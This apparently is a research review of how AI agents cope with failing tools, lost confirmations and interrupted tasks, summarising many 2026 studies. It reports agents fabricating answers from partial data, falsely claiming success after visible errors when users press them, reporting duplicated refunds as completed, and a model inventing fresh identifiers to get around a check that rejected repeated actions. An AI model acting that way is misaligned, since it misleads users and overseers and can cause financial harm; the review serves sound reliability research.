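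Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and accepted any valid route to it. Runs that ended in neither a correct answer nor a fabricated one counted as honest failures, even if the agent gave no answer. Two other models that applied these three categories to a sample agreed on 94% of runs, but on only 67% when they had to choose between more detailed descriptions, such as a retry loop or a drift from the original goal.

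| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that a success rate would hide.

Some of the fabrications may be ordinary mistakes, because the published rates don't subtract the errors that agents make when nothing fails. This matters most for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the tool's result in 30% of tasks even when the tool worked (Soni, 2026, *ToolFailBench*).

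| Failure | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script stops with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
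| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to the most fabrication with every model. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The fabrication rate when data is actually missing is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this failure, it changed nothing. For instance, a reply with a single row can't lose half its rows. If every fabrication came from the runs that did lose data, the rate in those runs would be about 56%, which is the upper limit.

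Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of failure determines how agents fail more than the model does, but this result depends heavily on one type of failure, partial data. Across the other eight types, fabrication rates range only from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models. It is safer to conclude that partial data is unusually likely to lead to fabrication.

Denied permission had the opposite effect, and agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. They rarely found the second route, and the test's rules also barred them from unlocking the file themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that ban on 24 tasks, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 8B reached only 4.2%. An owner who locked the file on purpose would not want an agent to unlock it, so the honest failures were often the best outcome.

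### Accepting bad data at first contact

An agent might fabricate because it has retried many times, filled its conversation with confusing errors and is running out of steps. Kaynar and colleagues argue that it usually happens much earlier. The agent takes the bad data for good data as soon as it arrives, and builds its answer on it. They call this "silent ingestion". Their first evidence comes from counting how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed, in runs with lasting failures:

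| Retries of the same call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% |

These numbers are evidence against the idea that long struggles produce fabrication, but they don't show that retrying prevents it. A call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so runs with partial data almost always fall in the first row and raise its fabrication rate. Without those runs, the rate would be roughly 15%. When access was denied, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs, however often they retried.

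For partial data and malformed output, Kaynar and colleagues therefore counted repeats of the affected call itself. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated it at most once. That fits their account, but an agent can also notice bad data and switch to another tool without repeating the call. Only 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

The best evidence comes from a test that kept the task, the affected call and the duration of the failure the same and changed only the reply. Each version had 324 runs:

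| Reply | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Replacing partial data with a clear refusal cut fabrication by more than half overall. The rate fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 8B. The rate of honest failure hardly changed, so the main gain was in correct answers. Agents that knew the data was unavailable often found it elsewhere. In the main experiment, denied permission probably led to so few correct answers because a lock on a real file stops every tool that tries to read it.

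Kaynar and colleagues ran another test that supports the same account. They told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when agents were denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when they received partial data. An agent that doesn't know rows are missing has no reason to think the instruction applies. A second model that monitored the agents also helped least with partial data.

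Agents also accept bad data from tools they don't need. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) compares answers with and without a tool that returns corrupted results. Models that solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own adopted the corrupted result on about half of the problems they could otherwise solve. In more than 10% of runs, agents even adopted an answer to an unrelated question.

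### Knowing about a failure and still misreporting it

If agents fabricate because they miss the failure, they should be honest when an error message tells them about it. Sethi and colleagues, who force the agent to call a tool that never returns a usable value, found just that. When the reply had the status "error", none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was dishonest, meaning a fabrication or a refusal with a false reason. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what stood in place of the value:

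| Reply with status "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The first two rates overstate the problem because an answer that only repeats the placeholder or the garbled text counts as a fabrication, and few users would believe an answer that gives their balance as "[REDACTED]".

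A truncated reply seems to be most dangerous when what remains is enough to produce an answer. That would explain why the last row differs from the experiment with partial data, where cut-off replies did the most harm. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the agent has nothing to report, while an agent with half a sales table can still calculate a total.

Agents may claim success even after an explicit error if the user pushes for a result. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed with a visible error message, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 34.0% of its responses and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%.

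For the three models with a published breakdown, nearly all of these false claims came from two kinds of request. When the user forced a choice, 85.0% of responses falsely claimed success, and the rate was also high when the user pressed the agent to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero for neutral or merely urgent requests, which agrees with the result for Gemini. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause, but the models had clearly received the error message.

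Agents can also report a number after a specific warning that it is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The server returned a wrong count, for example by ignoring a condition, and nothing in the reply revealed the error. Seven open models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs.

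The software around the agent could detect most of the errors by sending extra queries and checking that the counts added up, but when it warned the agents, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. The agents had taken in the warning, since after an earlier version of it their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in clean runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. An answer that gives a number and mentions the warning is less misleading than a confident one, but the scoring treats both as wrong. The tasks also asked for a count, which may have encouraged agents to give one.

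Newer models had the same trouble with the silent failure but responded differently to the warning:

| Model | Wrong answers, no warning | Wrong answers, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% |

Sol was the worst of the three models at finding the problem on its own but by far the best at acting on the warning. A test that reported only one of these rates would rank the models wrongly on the other skill.

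### Does reasoning help?

The two main experiments appear to disagree about reasoning. Kraishan paired three reasoning models, which think at length before they act, with ordinary models from the same families. Each cell gives the reasoning model's rate first:

| Family | Noticed the failure | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
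| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across all pairs, the reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Qwen accounts for much of both differences. Claude's lower rate of noticing was not significant in every analysis, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

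Kaynar and colleagues instead stopped the same four agents from writing out their reasoning before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and it rose for every model. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. This suggests that writing a thought such as "this list looks incomplete" gives an agent a chance to catch bad data before using it.

Both results can be true because the experiments compare different things. Kraishan's ordinary models could still write remarks between tool calls, so that experiment compares some visible reasoning with additional thinking. Kaynar and colleagues compare written reasoning with none. In two of Kraishan's pairs, the models were also trained separately, so they may differ in more than how long they think.

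The studies also measure different outcomes, with Kraishan measuring whether the agent mentions a problem in its next message and Kaynar and colleagues measuring whether the final answer is false. One plausible but untested explanation for the pattern in the table is that a reasoning model spots a problem while thinking and changes its plan without mentioning it. Kraishan's method would record this as the agent changing its action without noticing the problem.

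The experiments agree that reasoning did not noticeably improve recovery. Kraishan's reasoning models recovered 2.4 points less often than the ordinary ones, a difference well within chance. The rate of correct answers stayed at about 45.5% when written reasoning was removed, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Reasoning seems to have made agents more honest about missing data.

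Other studies give mixed results on thinking modes. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 41.9% of tasks with faulty tools, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary version. The gain was about 7 points when calls crashed or timed out, but only about 3 when sources conflicted or values arrived in an unexpected form. Part of the gain may come from the thinking version being better at the tasks in general. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) instead measures how often models invent tool use when no suitable tool exists, and finds that switching on Qwen3's thinking mode makes this more common.

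## Experiments on actions cut off before confirmation

When the request for the $83 refund times out, the shop's agent risks paying the customer twice if it retries, or never paying them if it assumes the refund went through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a third mistake, undoing an action without knowing whether it took place. Here, the agent could take back $83 that the customer never received.

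### Four safeguards and their gaps

Engineers had remedies for this problem long before AI agents existed. For the refund, they would work like this:

1. The agent framework gives the refund a fixed identifier, which every attempt at this refund shares.
2. Before sending the request, the framework writes in a permanent log, called a ledger, that the refund is in progress.
3. The request carries the identifier as an idempotency key. The payment service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the first result without paying again.
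4. After a crash or timeout, the framework looks in the ledger for unfinished actions and asks the payment service about each one. This is the reconciliation step. If the refund exists, the framework marks it complete. If not, it sends the request again with the same key.

| Safeguard | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier | Links all attempts to one refund | Has no effect if the payment service ignores it |
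| Record before sending | Tells a restarted agent that it was making a refund | Looks the same whether or not the refund went through |
| Target that rejects repeats | Makes a retry safe | Doesn't tell anybody that a refund is unfinished |
| Reconciliation | Shows whether the refund exists | Misses a request that is still on its way |

### Removing the safeguards

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what happens when some of these safeguards are missing. Xu recorded 96 replies from two models in 24 invented cases, then replayed the proposed actions through several versions of a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions. Each action added an alert to a list, created or updated a ticket, or moved a case from one state to another.

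There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each without a failure. The ten classes of failure included crashes at different points around the action, lost replies, duplicate deliveries, invalid authorisation and errors in saving data. A separate database at the target recorded every change that took effect, so Xu could compare the runtime's account with what had really happened. These counts were the same on both platforms:

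| Version of the runtime | Repeated effects | Successful recoveries | Outcome unclear after a crash that followed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0/200 | 300/300 | 0/100 |
| No ledger-related safeguards | 0/300 | 200/300 | 0/100 |
| No reconciliation | 0/200 | 0/100 in a later test on Linux | 100/100 |
| Each of three simpler designs | 117/200 | No recovery procedure | 34/100 |

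The version without reconciliation never repeated a change, but after every such crash it couldn't determine whether the change had happened. The simpler designs left the outcome unknown less often, presumably because many of them ran the action again and got a reply.

A third of recoveries failed in the version without the ledger-related safeguards. That version lacked four features at once, including the record before sending and the final entry on completion, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Xu also reports that none of the 170 changes checked in this version had a final ledger entry, but that is expected almost by definition, because the version doesn't write one.

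The 0/200 and 117/200 figures come from crashes and duplicate deliveries. Xu couldn't verify that the planned reply losses had occurred in the original trials, so a follow-up test reran the reply-loss trials with better records. Each simpler design repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, and the full design in none. In the other 34 trials, the action was to move a case from one state to another. The target accepted this only if the case was still in its old state, so it rejected the second attempt. An operation with such a condition can be safe to repeat even without a key.

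The full design completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest design (3.0 compared with 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 compared with 318.8 on Linux). On Windows, the median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for its model, but the 95th percentile rose by 1.3 seconds. The full design also did not mark an action complete until it had saved evidence of that action. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

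Because Xu recorded the models' proposals beforehand, no model had to decide whether to retry, so the experiment tests the runtime and does not test a model's judgement. It also covers one runtime on one machine at a time, with a target built to honour the keys. Both platforms used the same recorded proposals, so their agreement shows that the program behaves consistently but not that the result holds for new cases.

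### What models do when they have to decide

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) left the decision to the models. The experiment covered 25,930 runs with nine models and several agent frameworks. It used six simulated services, such as billing, email and tickets, and compared each run with a record of the changes that took effect.

When a change had gone through but the agent got only a timeout, six frontier models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%. The frontier models usually checked the service's records before doing anything else. When the agent got a server error (code 500) instead, the rates were 8% and 47%, so even the frontier models sometimes took an error message as proof that nothing had happened.

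Every task ended with an instruction that each action happen exactly once, which most real requests don't include. When Li removed it, the rate of duplicates after failures where the agent could check whether its action had gone through rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models tested and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) also found that the strongest models cope well. They gave 16 models tasks in simulated apps and made one write return a 500 error, whether or not the write had taken effect. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of tasks normally and 96.2% with this failure, and GPT-6 Astra stayed at about 91%. The average across all models fell from 69.5% to 56.6%.

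Agents mishandled the failed write in 49.7% of runs, but that figure includes retries that the app refused and cases where the agent didn't repeat a write that had never taken effect. About 41% of the mishandled runs, or roughly a fifth of all runs, produced a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are less consistent with Li's, since it lost 13 points here but duplicated only 1% of comparable writes in Li's test. This may be because the tasks differ and an agent can also fail by being too cautious.

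*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher duplicate rates. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 65.6% of runs with a lost confirmation produced a duplicate, compared with 14% for the same model in Li's test when a check could resolve the failure. The main reason is probably that the software in UndoBench repeats a failed call up to three times, so the model doesn't decide whether to retry. When Li tried similar automatic retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A simple retry rule removes most of the risk from brief failures, but it is harmful when the call moves money.

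Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, found that software that checks before retrying cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task at the highest failure rate. But they told the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the result is little evidence of how models behave without such instructions. They used one model and two tasks, with 25 runs in each setting.

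### When a check finds nothing

The frontier models that almost never duplicated a change after a lost confirmation did so in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way. In Li's test, such a request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. For the shop, that could look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent requests the $83 refund |
| 0:30 | The request times out |
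| 0:40 | The agent reads the order and finds no refund |
| 0:45 | The agent sends the request again, and the refund goes through |
| 1:30 | The first request goes through as well |

The customer ends up with $166, even though the agent checked first. If the first request had been permanently lost, the agent would have seen the same things up to 0:45, and retrying would have been correct.

Li proves that no rule based only on checking can avoid this. If a rule always completes the task within some time T when the original request never arrives, it must resend the request before T. But the original request may instead be slow and take effect after T. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases up to the moment it decides, so it resends the request here too, and both requests take effect. The proof applies to actions that aren't safe to repeat and don't accept a key.

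Waiting longer before the check works if there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive, but few services publish one. With Li's fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When the delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave that result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

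Agents can do worse when they are able to check whether a change went through. Frontier models duplicated about 30% of unprotected changes when they could look them up afterwards, but only 13% when the service offered no lookup. Without one, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the answer. Real staff might have to search the same incomplete records.

In some runs, the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success. The frontier models had duplicates in 74% of these runs. Being careful after the call can't help, because the agent sees no sign of a problem.

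The final report rarely warned the user, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Often it had no way of knowing that something had gone wrong, like the agents that added up half a sales table. Benchmarks can miss the error too. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites an experiment in which τ²-bench's scoring accepted a duplicated refund.

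### Who supplies the key, and who honours it

Keys prevent duplicates in both the slow-request and double-delivery cases if the first attempt includes one. In Li's original setup, only billing charges and posts on one social platform accepted keys. When Li added support to every action that needed it, agents supplied a key without special software in 98% of runs with a failure, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry.

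A key prevents duplicate changes only if the service checks it. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every change in 12 workflows, but services in only three used them to reject repeats, and duplicates fell only from 53.3% to 45.4% of runs. In a later test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, they added support to all 12 workflows, and duplicates disappeared. The recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, counting only tasks that the agent could complete in a matching clean run. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

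Models don't always keep track of the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a timed-out action, its original key and a guarantee that reusing the key was safe. Sol and Terra reused it every time. Luna reused it in all 40 cases when the prompt showed no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an unrelated key as a "Candidate recovery key". When the unrelated key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna reused the original in 39 cases. The test covers only four tasks, but a long conversation could easily contain keys from other actions.

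Trofimov and Novikov saw a related problem in a small pilot with gpt-oss-20b. The model often gave a new identifier to an action it had already carried out. When the software rejected a repeat, the model got around this by making up another identifier. It is safer for the framework to assign the identifier and keep it fixed, as Li recommends.

The framework then has to detect when two calls attempt the same action. It could compute the key from the call's contents, so that identical calls get identical keys. But a customer with two broken toasters may be owed two $35 refunds, and this method would block the second. Trofimov and Novikov tested the method on 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strictly the calls had to match. However, in 30 runs across all the recoveries they examined, it would also have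 matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

The Model Context Protocol gives agents little help when a call is cut off before confirmation. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but the standard annotations have no field for an idempotency key or for a way to look up the outcome of an earlier call. A tool can accept a key as an ordinary argument, but agents have to check each tool to find out whether it does. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47.2% of the rest had no annotations.

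### Changes that stop halfway

Unlike a refund, some actions have several parts and can stop partway through. Sah and colleagues interrupted four such actions, including a database migration and a file upload in parts. Automatic retries recovered none of the more than 300 runs that the agents could otherwise complete, even with keys added. Checking before retrying recovered 26%, all in a cloud deployment where the software could check which part was finished. In another workflow, the interrupted program left a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the software had no permitted way to remove it.

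Agents also leave work half-finished without any planned failure. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* examines recorded runs of agents that operate simulated apps by writing blocks of code. If a block adds an item to a cart, saves an address and then crashes while placing the order, the first two changes remain. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 possible cases and found 143 in which they could confirm that some changes had taken effect and judge what the agent did next. In 30 of these, the agent then did harm, and the damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. After weighting the sample, they estimate the rate of harm at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. In two-thirds of the harmful cases, the agent repeated a change. In the others, it deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

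Nearly all of these runs used older or smaller models, so the rate may not apply to the best current ones. Some of the wrong orders may have been planning errors that the crash didn't cause. The mix of harms is still useful to testers, because a search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the sample but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. A test that counts only duplicates would miss an agent that empties a customer's cart while trying to start again.

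## Experiments on stopping and resuming a whole task

When a whole run stops, the agent can lose much more than the outcome of one call. Suppose the program running the shop's agent crashes after the refund but before the warehouse ticket. Four things are at risk:

- the conversation, with the customer's complaint and every tool result
- the plan, such as the intention to file the ticket next
- changes to files and running programs, such as a half-written report
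- knowledge of pending actions, such as a refund that still lacks a confirmation

Some parts of a task's state can survive an interruption when others are lost. *ResearchGym* warns of "catastrophic context loss" when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, silently starts a new conversation instead of resuming the old one. The files remain, but the new conversation doesn't include what the agent had found or planned to do.

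Many projects therefore have agents work out the state of the task from files. In the project behind *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a spending limit stopped 29 agent runs, 12 of them partway through. New agents took over only the unfinished items and were told to read and complete the partial files left by the earlier agents. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a supervising program restarts a game-playing agent if it exits or shows no activity for 30 minutes. The game and the agent's files stay as they were, and the new conversation begins with a request to work out the current situation from them.

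Files can also mislead. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents' work records, describes a log that still lists a round of work as "in execution" although nothing is running. The question of where the work had stopped came up in a later session, but the entry stayed open. None of these projects compared its method with another, so they show that resuming from files can work but not how well.

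### Restoring the conversation and the environment together

An agent's conversation describes the state of its environment, so the two no longer match if software restores only one of them to an earlier point. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database changed. If the agent also keeps its full conversation, that conversation still describes writing a report that no longer exists.

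Existing tools each cover part of the problem:

| Method | What it restores | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework's checkpoint | Conversation, progress and sometimes files | Running programs and remote services |
| Checkpoint of an isolated environment | Files and running programs | Remote services and often the conversation |
| Corrective actions | Some changes to remote services | Running programs and most files |

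Planarian combines these methods. It saves local files and programs, and it records an action that would reverse each supported remote change. After restoring a checkpoint, it also describes the restored state to the agent. Some remote changes can't be reversed. The shop could restore an old address in its database, but it couldn't take back an email that a customer had already read.

### Going back to an earlier point

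In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to restore an agent's conversation and files together. Their software saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the agent's working folder at every model decision. An agent that is stuck can view up to 80 earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the notes from all abandoned attempts. It reuses logged tool results instead of running the calls again, so it doesn't repeat their outside effects, but it can't undo changes outside the folder.

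The test tasks, called MettleBench, are 82 engineering assignments adapted from five benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. Each has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order, and a program checks them. After a failed submission, the agent learns only about the first unmet requirement. The run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. Partial progress is the share of requirements met before the first unmet one, so an agent that meets the first seven of ten scores 70%, even if it also meets the last two.

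Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with three alternatives. "Continue" leaves the conversation and files as they are. "Restart" resets both but passes on a record of earlier failures. "Safety review" works like "continue", except that a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: progress | GPT-5.4 mini: success | GPT-5.4 mini: progress |
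|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and build a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. With "continue", it repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. It made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. With "restart", it got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and none of the 26 restarts produced a complete solution. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

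The best evidence for restoring both parts together comes from switching off one feature of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes from earlier attempts | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files gave worse results than never going back to an earlier point (62.2%). When only the conversation is restored, the agent's history ends at the earlier point, but its folder still contains the changes it made afterwards.

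The gains are probably larger on MettleBench than they would be on ordinary work. MettleBench includes only tasks that fail if the agent does the steps in the wrong order, and many involve operations that the usual tools can't reverse. On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind solved 83.1% of the 89 tasks, only four more than "continue" (78.7%), while "restart" solved 70.8%. The agents also had a checker to alert them to each failure, which many agents in ordinary use lack.

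These agents got stuck through their own mistakes, not because someone stopped their programs. Each comparison keeps the model the same and changes the recovery software, so it mainly tests the framework, although the model still has to choose a good checkpoint and write a useful note. In a more tightly controlled test, Zhuang and colleagues copied the final state of 50 failed runs and had agents try again from each copy. Agents that could only continue from that state rescued 4 of the 50 runs, while agents that could go back to an earlier point rescued 15.

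*SecondChance* (2026) instead keeps the starting point fixed and changes the model. Each model continues from the same state, saved just after an error, and can act only after the software verifies that the state has been restored. This design tests the model, though a run can still fail because the framework rejects the restored conversation. The benchmark reports those cases separately.

### Why the newest checkpoint may be the wrong one

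A checkpoint can accurately preserve a bad state. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe an agent that is editing a document. The agent saves an approved version as checkpoint A, then an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. When a tool call later fails, starting over would repeat the approved work, and restoring B, the newest checkpoint, would bring back the rejected edit. The agent should resume from A if the approval still applies and a retry is allowed.

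Zhang and Liu compared restoring the newest checkpoint with restoring the newest approved checkpoint. In all four scripted cases and all 20 cases with documents written by a model, the first rule restored a rejected version and the second restored an earlier, approved one. Every final document still passed its checks under both rules because the agent repaired the rejected version afterwards, so a test that checks only the final document would miss the difference.

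The experiment tests the framework's rules, because the model wrote text but didn't choose the checkpoint. The rule was to pick the newest checkpoint, so it always led to B. The result therefore doesn't show how often real systems choose badly, or that starting from B did any harm.

In another of their experiments, a scripted task failed at its second, fourth or eighth step. Starting over wasted 2, 4 or 8 actions, respectively, while restoring the latest good checkpoint wasted only the failed action.

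Sometimes no checkpoint is safe to continue from. An approval may have expired, or an action outside the document may still be unresolved, so a retry could repeat it. Zhang and Liu's software correctly stopped in all 24 test runs of this kind and continued in all 12 where it should have. The software followed rules the researchers supplied, so the test doesn't show that an agent could work out for itself when to stop.

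### Resuming compared with starting again

Keeping completed work saves effort, but it also keeps any errors in the conversation. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off most directly in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*. They interrupted each of 1,920 runs, covering 30 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with one temporary failure, either early or about 70% of the way through. The failure was a tool error, a timeout, a rate limit or a garbled model reply.

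The software then resumed with an error notice, or restarted with the tools reset to their original state. Two further options were to redo only the interrupted turn, meaning the work on one user message, and to resume with an added description of the tools' actual state. After early failures, restarting succeeded more often with every model:

| Model | Resumed | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 91/120 (76%) | 112/120 (93%) |
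| Mistral Small 3.2 | 26/32 (81%) | 31/32 (97%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 29/48 (60%) | 43/48 (90%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 24/40 (60%) | 40/40 (100%) |

The main result comes from 120 runs, but these amount to fewer than 120 independent observations because tool errors and timeouts always led to the same outcome on the same task, and the two failures on the model's side nearly always did. Each model had its own set of tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

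Restarting costs more when the agent has already done a lot of work. Suppose a full run uses energy E and the failure comes after the agent has used S. Restarting uses S + E in total, while resuming uses about E if it wastes nothing. Dividing by the success rates gives the energy per correct result, which includes the energy of failed runs. Restarting is then cheaper when

S ÷ E < (success rate after restarting ÷ success rate after resuming) − 1

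With the Qwen3 30B rates above, the right-hand side is 0.23, so restarting uses less energy per correct result only when the failure comes in roughly the first quarter of a task. The actual cutoff is somewhat later, because resumed agents used more energy than the unfinished work should have needed. Consistent with this, restarting used 22% less energy per correct result after early failures, and resuming used 24% less after late ones.

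Redoing only the interrupted turn was often a good compromise. These are the results for Qwen3 30B after a late tool error:

| Recovery | Correct runs | Energy per correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28/30 | 1,833 J |
| Redo the interrupted turn | 27/30 | 1,439 J |
| Resume with the tools' actual state | 26/30 | 1,543 J |
| Resume with an error notice | 24/30 | 1,510 J |

The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, and so is the energy difference between redoing the turn and resuming.

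Two features of the design favour restarting. Panigrahy and colleagues chose tasks that the model had already solved several times in a row, so a fresh attempt was likely to work. The simulated tools could also be reset, whereas an agent at a real shop might issue the same refund twice if it started over.

A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence that resuming from the newest state can be harmful than the document example does. In this experiment, a tool accepted a wrong action without reporting an error. When runs in which the agent corrected the mistake itself are excluded, agents that resumed from the newest state succeeded in 3 of 13 runs, and agents that restarted succeeded in 12 of 13. The exclusion means the two groups of runs don't match exactly, but the gap is large.

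This design tests the framework and the model together, because the framework determines what the agent keeps and the result depends on how well the model uses what is kept.

### Tests that stop the program

Panigrahy and colleagues kept the agent's program running throughout. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks by simulating crashes and, in some tests, killing the process. The tests used fixed scripts instead of a language model, so they measure only the frameworks.

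The frameworks resumed tasks differently. LangGraph didn't repeat completed steps after a pause for human approval, but it did repeat them after a crash, even when it had saved their results. CrewAI also reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation. The library pydantic-graph couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step. If a framework reruns a payment before the model gets control, the model can't prevent it.

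*The Hidden Footprint* (2026) tested whether an agent could remember a code after a restart, which is much easier than resuming in the middle of an action. The researchers told the agent the code, let the program exit between turns, and asked a new process for the code. Five frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen, passed with three runs each. CrewAI failed its single run.

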